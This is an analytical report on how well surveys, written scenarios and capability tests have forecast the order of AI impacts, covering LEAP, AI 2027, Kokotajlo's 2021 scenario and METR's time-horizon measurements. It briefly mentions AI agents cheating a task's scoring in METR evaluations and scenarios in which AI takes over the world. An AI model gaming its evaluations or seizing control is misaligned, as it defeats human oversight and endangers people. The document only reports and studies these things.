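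Choosing forecasters for their short-term accuracy may not help much in predicting later impacts. In the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected them later. The median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

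The panel has started to adjust its forecasts. In Wave 8 the institute repeated a 2025 question about AI's impact by 2040. On the question's scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. These changes are modest after a year in which so many forecasts had failed, and about three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

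### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In the first wave of LEAP, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario had best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The institute published these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios, and they were widely repeated in that form, which the panel's answers did not support.

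A critic objected in November 2025 that an expected share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster can expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, if a panellist thinks there is a 51% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel would call it rapid, it is unclear whether they should answer 51% or 100%. The institute accepted the point and corrected both the report and its public summary to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. One co-author still defended the format because it gives a vague question a measurable outcome, which lets the institute reward accurate forecasts.

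The critic also thought the slow scenario was too fast. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected less progress had no lower option. The author replied that choosing the slow scenario as the "best match" also covers slower progress, and that the scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. Some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. An average of the answers is less reliable when readers disagree about whether the same scenario describes near-AGI or the present day.

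Each scenario bundles many capabilities together, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in the order of impacts. In the slow scenario, household robots make coffee while scientific breakthroughs remain almost entirely human. By late 2026, AI had already gone beyond that scenario in mathematics. The institute told panellists that some capabilities might advance faster than others and asked them to choose the best overall fit, which is reasonable for measuring general speed. But a panellist who expected rapid progress in mathematics and slow progress in robotics would probably have chosen "moderate", and that answer would have hidden the difference between the two fields, which is the most useful part of the forecast. Karger and colleagues used similar bundles, although they asked respondents for their own probabilities.

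### Disagreement about AI or about its effects

Karger and colleagues found that economists, on average, assigned a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Yet the median forecast for annual economic growth in 2030 was 2.5% in all five groups, only slightly above the usual official forecasts of about 2%. Even if progress is rapid, the economists expected growth of 3.5% in 2050 and a fall in the share of adults who work or look for work from 62% to 55% by then. The experts as a whole attributed about half of that fall to AI, equivalent to roughly 10 million lost jobs.

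These forecasts imply an order that Christiano's slow takeoff rules out. AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030, but two decades later the economy would still be growing at a rate similar to some seen after the Second World War. Explosive growth would therefore not be an early impact. The weak-link models give one reason this could happen. Another possible explanation for the forecasts is that respondents found the rapid scenario hard to imagine and stayed close to familiar numbers. The survey provides no way to distinguish between the two explanations.

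The paper also found that most of the disagreement in long-term forecasts came from different views of what the same AI would do to the economy, rather than different expectations of AI progress. Disagreement within each group was larger than the differences between groups, and LEAP likewise found few consistent differences between economists, computer scientists and people in industry. The common view that economists are cautious about AI and technologists are excited is therefore too simple, at least for people who agree to join a forecasting panel.

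In August 2026, Anthropic researchers put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of the company's staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seem to agree about how automation affects jobs but disagree about how much automation is coming.

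The researchers then put each person's answers into an economic model. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the median result for growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the adults and 17.1% for the staff, and that beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap. Everyone's answers go through the same model, so any difference in the results comes from the answers. The procedure therefore cannot detect the kind of disagreement that Karger and colleagues found. A person who expects AI to be very capable but thinks regulation will keep it from affecting the economy much still gets a high growth figure.

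The median member of the public in Karger and colleagues' survey predicted growth of 2.5%, less than half of what Anthropic's model derived from similar people's beliefs about their work. The samples and questions differ, but a gap this large suggests that the model leaves out delays people expect, or that people have not thought through what their beliefs imply. Anthropic's staff are also an unusual comparison group because they have early access to the best models and do work that suits AI, and many would become richer if they were right.

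Time savings partly reflect what AI can do and partly reflect its effect on work. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff but only 26% of the adults said it lets them finish a task in a quarter of the time or less. Both groups could be describing their own jobs accurately. If so, part of their disagreement about the future comes from their different experiences with AI today, and that part should shrink as AI spreads into more kinds of work.

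Some of the disagreement between technologists and economists may persist. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that the two groups stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that they start from different beliefs about the world rather than about AI. Someone who thinks abrupt historical change is rare will interpret an AI system's new proof or record score differently from someone who thinks such change sometimes happens.

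In a Forecasting Research Institute survey in spring 2026, about 80% of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public alike expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like the world of 2026 (Pethokoukis, 2026, *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*). They also expected AI to get much better. Their forecast could be right about shops, offices and growth figures and still be badly wrong about computer security, where the forecasters in Epoch AI's study made their largest error on any test.

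## Written scenarios checked against what happened

Someone who writes a scenario has to commit to an order of events, unlike most survey respondents. Scenario writers usually describe the most likely next year, treat it as having happened, and then describe the year after that. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) covers 2022 to 2026 this way, and *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method to reach superintelligence. Enough time has passed to compare much of both with what happened.

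### What a story adds to a list of probabilities

Writing a scenario forces the writer to decide which events come first and how they affect each other. A forecaster can give AI agents a 60% chance of wide use and chip export controls a 40% chance without saying which would come first, or whether the controls would delay the agents. Writing the scenario forwards from the present, without a planned ending, also reduces a common bias. Most authors know how their story will end and arrange events to get there, although nobody arranges real events that way.

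Writing out a scenario in detail can change the writer's mind about how plausible it is. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that a future that seemed crazy may turn out to consist of sensible steps, while one that seemed reasonable may have plot holes that the writer can't fix. The AI 2027 team found such a hole when they tried to write an ending in which people slow AI down for as long as it takes to make it safe, even if that is years. Eli Lifland, a co-author, told Filan (2026), in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that they could not make the geopolitics realistic. They settled for an ending in which a delay of a few months happens to be enough.

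Writing a scenario can also raise questions that nobody has asked. In 2021, Kokotajlo wondered how chatbots would learn to talk about their own feelings only because his story had reached a year in which millions of people were asking them about those feelings.

The drawback of a detailed story is that it is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. The first three chapters of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario contain about 35 checkable claims. If each independently had a 90% chance of being right, the chance of all being right would be about 2.5%. Claims in a story depend on one another, which raises that figure, but one wrong detail is still a poor reason to reject a whole scenario. It matters more whether later events in the scenario depended on that detail.

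Choosing the most likely event at every step also makes the story too calm. Lifland gives the example of a wild event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It never enters the story because it is unlikely in any given month, although the chance of at least one such event in two years is about 52%. Lifland thinks AI 2027 should probably have included more shocks, but each one would have been easy for critics to attack.

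### A list and a random generator

In 2020 Kokotajlo tried using chance to build scenarios. He grouped possible early impacts into six loose categories: inputs to AI such as chips, technical tools, human effectiveness, attitudes toward AGI, precursors to AGI, and shifts in the balance of power. He suspected that people who imagine a future usually start from one striking feature and invent a past to justify it. He also doubted that anyone could read a list of probabilities and picture a truly random result, so he and Bergal built a button that generated one.

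The button ignored links between possibilities, so it could badly distort how often they occurred together. Suppose cheap robots and mass automation each have a 30% chance, and cheap robots would raise the chance of mass automation to 80%. Both then happen in 24% of futures, and exactly one happens in 12%. The button would produce both in only 9% of futures and exactly one in 42%.

Users could discard a future that looked silly, or toss a coin between two possibilities that contradicted each other. Drawing five years at a time was a better fix, and Kokotajlo wrote one history that way. His first draw included the automation of human labour, so he described about ten million Americans losing driving jobs by 2025. A separate random draw put AGI in 2029. At the end of 2024, self-driving cars carried only a tiny share of American ride-hailing trips. This is weak evidence against the procedure,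 because the draw was random rather than a best guess, and there is only one real history to compare it with.

Individual entries are easier to check. Kokotajlo wrote that code autocompletion could multiply programmers' productivity. This was right but too modest, since AI agents now do much of the coding at AI companies. He also thought theorem provers might help with alignment research that involves proofs, but AI's most famous proofs so far are in pure mathematics. Chip-making was already concentrated in a handful of places in 2020. Kokotajlo pointed out that a country could use this to restrict AI research elsewhere, and the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022.

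Persuasion tools are the doubtful case. Kokotajlo imagined software that could win over spies or let governments control their populations, but nothing that powerful has visibly appeared.

The list as a whole could hardly be proved wrong, because it gave no dates and included both faster and slower progress in chips, and both better espionage and better defences against it. It was a good reminder of what to consider, but a forecast of order needs a year for each event.

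### The 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Collier went through it with him in 2026, and most of the outcomes below come from that review.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026 | Over a billion do |
| AI assistants become useful for serious work in 2026 | Happened, after agents spread in 2025 |
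| AI has not accelerated world growth by 2026 | Correct |
| America and China fight over chips in 2024 | The fight began in late 2022 |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts in 2025 | Happened in 2022, against people who didn't know their opponent was an AI |
| New factories start to end the chip shortage in 2024 | Nearly all ran late, and the shortage got worse |
| AI propaganda becomes powerful between 2024 and 2026 | Apparently much weaker than predicted |
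| The internet splits into separate political territories by 2026 | Did not happen |

Kokotajlo made his technical predictions by asking what people would obviously try next. A program that predicts text can become a chatbot. A chatbot can write notes to itself before it answers, and several chatbots can check one another's work. He called such arrangements "bureaucracies", and they are close to what developers now call agent frameworks. He says he was partly lucky with the exact years. He expected developers to train agents on games, but they mostly used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He says he should have foreseen this, because processing a game's images is expensive and a chatbot that plays Minecraft would earn little extra revenue.

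He is less sure why the propaganda never came. His usual explanation was that governments, companies and political campaigns had been slower to use AI for bad purposes than he feared, but he now doubts this. He may instead have extended the wrong trend. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to lean left and to use their moderation rules to influence debate, so he expected them to do the same with AI, and their opponents to build a separate internet. Instead, many companies stopped using moderation this way, and some began to support Donald Trump. Some users did move to politically friendlier networks such as Truth Social and Bluesky, but AI was not a major reason.

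Collier adds that giving a model a political slant has proved hard, because models trained on similar text end up with similar opinions. A company that wanted to influence its users subtly would also have to measure changes in their views quickly enough to train a model on the results.

Kokotajlo also thinks the propaganda might be as strong as he predicted without anyone noticing, since the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. That could be true, but the same argument doesn't work for the prediction of separate internets, each with its own email and payment systems, because everyone would have noticed them.

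Kokotajlo accepts that he overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories. Collier suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress tend to underestimate how long physical work takes. Kokotajlo replied that this did not describe his record, because his scenario had no wave of robots and did not have self-driving cars coming soon. That is a fair defence of the scenario, but it is not evidence that physical work goes quickly. Chip factories, the one large building programme he expected to go quickly, ran late, as did the hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines covered by the 2022 forecasting tournament.

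An outsider who graded the story found that its claims became less accurate the further they got from 2021. According to *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), 7 of 9 claims about 2022 were completely right, 5 of 10 about 2023, and 7 of 16 about 2024. The grader also had the impression that specific technical claims were more accurate than claims about society.

A good record up to 2026 is weak evidence for what Kokotajlo expected next. In his unfinished chapter for 2027, AI takes over the world. He later said that readers who thought AGI was more than 20 years away had found the published part plausible, and he believed they had missed where it was heading. Another explanation is that chatbots, agents and ordinary growth fit almost every theory of AI. Christiano, Yudkowsky and Narayanan could all have accepted most of the story up to 2026 and still disagreed about 2027.

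### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its AI comes close to automating all coding in early 2027, takes over the rest of AI research during the year, and reaches superintelligence in December. Robots that build more robots transform the physical economy from 2028. Most workers therefore feel the effects after AI has taken over AI research, the reverse of the order Erdil and Barnett predicted. The authors chose 2027 because it was roughly the single year they thought most likely. Their median dates were later because they thought AGI could take much longer.

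AI Futures Project's first self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. The best score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

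In August 2026 the authors raised their estimate to between 70% and 90% of the story's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. In the story, superintelligence arrives 32 months after publication. At 70% of that pace it would take about 46 months, until early 2029, and at 90% about 36 months, until spring 2028. Part of the increase may come from dropping the mid-2025 test predictions, which had gone badly.

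The separate measures also suggest that the story's predictions are not all late by the same proportion, so a single figure for pace could hide changes in their order. Revenue has run ahead of the story, while AI's contribution to the speed of AI research has lagged well behind. In the story, AI makes progress in AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. By February the AI Futures Project thought it had overestimated the starting point, and its new estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 was about the same as its old estimate for spring 2025. A randomised trial by METR had found that programmers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools. Anthropic's technical staff later reported that AI doubled their coding speed, but the AI Futures Project thought AI was helping much less with the rest of AI research.

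Coding has come first, as in the story. Everything in the story after 2026 depends on the next step, in which automated coding quickly leads to automated research. METR's later estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before is the best sign so far that this step may happen, though people still choose most of the research questions.

*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), an independent check posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, follows 53 predictions and counts 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Evidence was only beginning to emerge for another 13, and 9 were not yet testable. The 27 predictions that were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track make up 51% of the total, but 87% of the 31 with a clear status.

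The tracker notes that risks were arriving before the general capabilities that were supposed to produce them. Most of the predicted capabilities arrived late, but in April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws by itself. The tracker compares this with Agent-2, a model that appears in the story in early 2027, and concludes that it came about a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares it with Agent-1, which is already a good hacker in late 2025, and by that comparison it came a few months late. The evidence that hacking skills arrive early is therefore weaker than the tracker suggests, although forecasters in the AI Digest's survey about 2025 also expected them later than they arrived.

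Staff at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had helped with the original timelines for AI 2027 and had been more sceptical than its authors. The conflict between the American government and AI companies struck them most. In the story, the Defense Department gradually gives OpenBrain more work, and people who sympathise with AI safety later lose their influence or their jobs. In reality, the Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025 and declared the company a "supply chain risk" seven months later, after it refused to cross certain lines. A judge blocked the designation. AI 2027 predicted that safety would become a test of loyalty, but not that the government would act against a leading company.

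The largest part of the story that has not happened so far concerns China. In the story, China's government combines the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and steals OpenBrain's model in early 2027. By August 2026 the authors had seen no sign of the projects being combined. They also said their worst prediction was about public attention to AI, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no progress.

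### Technical steps and institutional responses

Both scenarios suggest that the next technical step is easier to foresee than how governments, companies and voters will respond to it. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, provides a longer record for a rough test. Each edition since 2018 has ended with predictions for the following 12 months, which the report grades a year later. Of 69 graded predictions, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. The table covers predictions made from 2018 to 2024 and counts each partly right one as half right.

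| Type of prediction | Number graded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Industry (adoption, products and company behaviour) | 10 | 75% |
| Policy | 6 | 67% |
| Research | 16 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% |
| Investment | 4 | 38% |

The low scores for geopolitics and investment fit the idea that institutions are harder to predict, and the low score for hardware fits Kokotajlo's mistake about chip factories. But policy scored slightly higher than research, and companies, which are also institutions, scored highest. The samples are also so small that one more correct prediction about geopolitics would have raised that category's score to 63%, the same as research.

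The report's explanation of its misses, that most were wrong about timing rather than direction, is more useful than the ranking. One prediction from 2018 was that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. It counted as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Other predictions had the right trend but the wrong company. A prediction that is three years off may still be a useful warning for most investors or officials, but it can mislead someone working out the order of AI impacts, because an error of that size can be enough to reverse two events.

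Institutional changes are hard to predict partly because they can depend on a few people. Kokotajlo says his prediction of a divided internet failed in part because Elon Musk bought Twitter and many of its left-wing users stayed. By contrast, many laboratories look for new techniques, so a technique is likely to appear even if one laboratory fails to find it. Its date can still be hard to predict, as the experts' mistake about mathematics and programming showed.

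The errors about institutions also go in both directions. Export controls came about two years before Kokotajlo expected them, while China's consolidation is late or may never happen. Planners therefore can't correct such forecasts by adding a standard delay, but they can prepare for a government response that comes early, late or against an unexpected target. The clearest miss in *Situational Awareness*, another long forecast that predicted AGI by 2027, was similar. The forecast predicted that open-source models would fade, but *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reports that they did not. That result depends on what companies decide to publish as well as on what they can build.

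### Authors who grade themselves

Scenario authors have an interest in having their predictions judged accurate. *Introducing AI 2027*, an essay by one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, says of the 2021 scenario that he "got it all right" before listing the exceptions. Kokotajlo was more critical of himself. He told Collier that he had basically been wrong about propaganda, and he couldn't recall any sign that an AI had mostly written a popular LessWrong post, which he had predicted for 2025.

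The AI Futures Project's grading also contains evidence of good faith. The project averaged over categories to get its headline figure of 65%. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% or more, but 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and the project thought that gave one subject too much weight. It also disclosed an error in a graph published with the scenario. AI's time horizon on coding tasks had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph, but 1.04 times the pace in the corrected calculation.

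That gap shows how much depends on choices graders make after the results are in. Tests can also change. *Checking in on AI-2027* had to judge a prediction about the computer-use test OSWorld against a revised version, because developers no longer used the original. The revision raised one model's score from 28% to 36% and lowered another's from 38% to 31%. Vague wording leaves graders even more room for judgment. Some of the qualitative claims in AI 2027 were already true when it appeared, and one reader complained that it never specified what it meant by saying that companies would update their models "frequently".

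The State of AI Report limits this problem by setting thresholds and deadlines in advance, keeping the original wording, and publishing a reason for every verdict. Its authors still decide what counts as partly right. Its overall score would be 48% if every partly right prediction counted as wrong, and 67% if they all counted as right. For the predictions made in 2025, half of which were judged partly right, the range is 20% to 70%.

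Outside graders help, but few are fully independent. The person who graded the 2021 scenario spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland. The LessWrong tracker uses the AI Futures Project's grading as a reference point, and its author hopes to create urgency about safety. FutureSearch's check is stronger evidence because its forecasters had publicly expected slower progress. They moved their date for superhuman coders by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

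A harder problem is that there is nothing to compare the scenarios with. In 2021 Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce a story from that year that was equally detailed and more accurate. The AI 2027 team offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but the results disappointed Lifland. If a rival scenario started from the same month but had ordinary jobs automated before AI research, an outside grader could test which order was right instead of only measuring how far one scenario has fallen behind schedule.

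## What capability tests predict

Capability tests measure systems that already exist, whereas surveys and scenarios depend on what people can imagine. But the order in which models pass tests may not match the order of AI impacts, because test scores only describe performance on prepared tasks. Before a model can have an impact, it also has to handle the messier version of the same work and save people more time than they spend instructing and correcting it, and then people have to adopt it.

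### How METR measures a time horizon

A score of 80% on a programming test means little to anyone who doesn't know how hard the questions are. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. Identifying which of four files contains a shell script takes a person three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

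METR pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring, as METR explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

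chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent works alone. The agent is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault.

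In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed these tasks because its earlier set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

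### How far to trust the number

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals.

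The data are weakest for long tasks. The set that METR adopted in January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Soon afterwards, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compared the January set with its predecessor and found that the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI has almost equal difficulty with tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes, so a small improvement in that range greatly lengthens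 a model's horizon. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the best models of early 2025 had one of about an hour. Crossing this range probably explains some of the rapid growth between them, but it can't explain the growth since then.

For most impacts, a success rate of 50% is less relevant than the rate that an employer or a customer will accept. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long. If that ratio still holds, the formula gives these lengths for a model with a 27-hour horizon:

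| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The last row is an extrapolation, since METR doesn't publish horizons at 99%. Horizons may also fall less steeply as the required reliability rises. METR (2026) reported that other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100% and lower the 50% horizons by up to 35%. Even so, two uses of the same ability can become possible years apart if one needs higher reliability. If all horizons double every 3.6 months, a model that does 27-hour tasks 99% of the time would arrive about 28 months after one that does them half the time.

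### From tidy tasks to paid work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that scores the result. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects instead. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) with 240 projects that clients had already paid people to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

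METR's curve would have predicted higher scores. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours. GPT-5, one of the leading models in autumn 2025, had a horizon of about 3.6 hours, which implies success on 27% of 11.5-hour tasks. A 27-hour horizon implies 68%. The comparison is rough, because the projects vary in length and many involve images or video. But the predicted score was more than ten times the best actual score in 2025 and less than twice the best one in 2026. So we can't predict performance on paid work by scaling down the curve's predictions by a fixed factor. Someone who had done so in 2025 would have expected AI to have almost no effect on freelance work for much longer.

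Ability can vary just as much within a single job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. Even so, some of the company's researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). It would be hard to name the date on which AI automates this job, because the agents are much further along on some parts of it than on others.

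Models lag further behind on open-ended work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when given real tasks from its office. The six included the two models that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability.

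In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that METR's charts badly mislead people about what AI can do now. Naam converted models' scores on Epoch's index into METR-style horizons and compared them with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures for September imply that agents could succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

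A gap that large is a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as measures of ordinary work. But not all of the gap comes from weaker performance. METR confirms that a person can do each of its tasks, while researchers may give an agent a problem that has no solution. The two kinds of measurement may also compare AI with different people. METR's comparison is with someone new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, so a task that takes a newcomer ten hours may take only one for the person whose job is at stake.

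### Whether AI saves people time

A model can be capable of a task and still slow its user down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 fixes and improvements they wanted to make to projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each one, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

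The result surprised people who followed the tests, because the best models already had time horizons of around an hour. The comparison between contractors and maintainers helps explain it. The developers in the study knew their code so well that explaining a problem to an AI and checking its answer could take longer than solving it themselves. The result is much weaker evidence about newcomers or people writing a program from scratch.

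METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Developers from the earlier trial now took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to say how long any one task took.

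A trial can greatly understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks from it. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds 60% of the tasks that AI helps with, the trial will measure a saving of only 14%.

Asking developers directly avoids this problem but brings back a worse one, since in the first trial they were wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower. Their refusal to work without AI is better evidence than their estimates, because they gave up paid work. But it shows only that they prefer working with AI, perhaps because it makes the work more pleasant even when it isn't faster.

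METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more recent pilot in which everyone used AI but the model varied. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning models, and were randomly assigned either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. Because nobody has to give up AI, this design removes the main reason for refusing to take part. However, it can't measure the benefit of AI over no AI, and the pilot used only one task, whose outcome a computer could measure.

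### Work that a computer can check

Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI capability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a computer scores them, and the model learns from those that score well. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

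Checking also matters after training. If a user can test each result, an agent doesn't have to be reliable, because the user can run it again until it succeeds. On average, a good result then costs

(cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ chance of success

Suppose that a job would take a person eight hours and cost $800, and that an AI attempt costs $20 and succeeds a quarter of the time. If a computer can check each result for free, a good result costs $80 on average. If each check takes an expert two hours and costs $200, a good result from an equally capable AI costs $880, and hiring the person is cheaper.

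This suggests that AI will first change work whose results people can check easily and repeat at scale. Mathematics fits this description well, and so does much of computer security, because an attempt to break into a system usually either works or doesn't.

The calculation assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success, which overstates how much retrying helps. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at about another third. Running it again could help only with the rest.

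Other evidence goes against the rule. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, even though the index includes work such as floor plans and animations, and no program can decide whether a client would accept those. Skills that models learn on checkable tasks may carry over to such work. Conversation is an even bigger exception. People use chatbots largely for advice, writing and company, which no program can score. In those uses, mistakes often do little harm and the user can ask again, so work that tolerates errors can change early too.

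OpenAI's results are a different kind of exception. Engineers can test whether code for serving models runs quickly and gives the right output, but agents failed at this work three times out of four. Easy checking doesn't help much when a task depends on a large system that the agent doesn't understand.

A check may also cover only part of what people want. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. Code can pass every automatic test and still be too confusing for colleagues to maintain. The rule works best where the check and the goal are the same, as with a proof. It works less well for software that other people must maintain, and worse still for a school or a ministry, where people disagree about what counts as success.

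### Why a trend does not give a date

METR's graph has influenced many people who have never read its methods. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the graph "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". People often share it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers.

A planner might expect a major change once AI can do tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and estimated that AI would reach this point between late 2028 and early 2031. Extrapolating from the late 2026 figures gives earlier dates, but they still depend heavily on the starting point. On OpenAI's own research, its agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on that work was perhaps 2.7 hours, a tenth of METR's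 highest figure.

| Horizon in November 2026 | Doubling time | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 3.6 months | September 2027 |
| 27 hours | 7 months | June 2028 |
| 2.7 hours | 3.6 months | September 2028 |
| 2.7 hours | 7 months | May 2030 |

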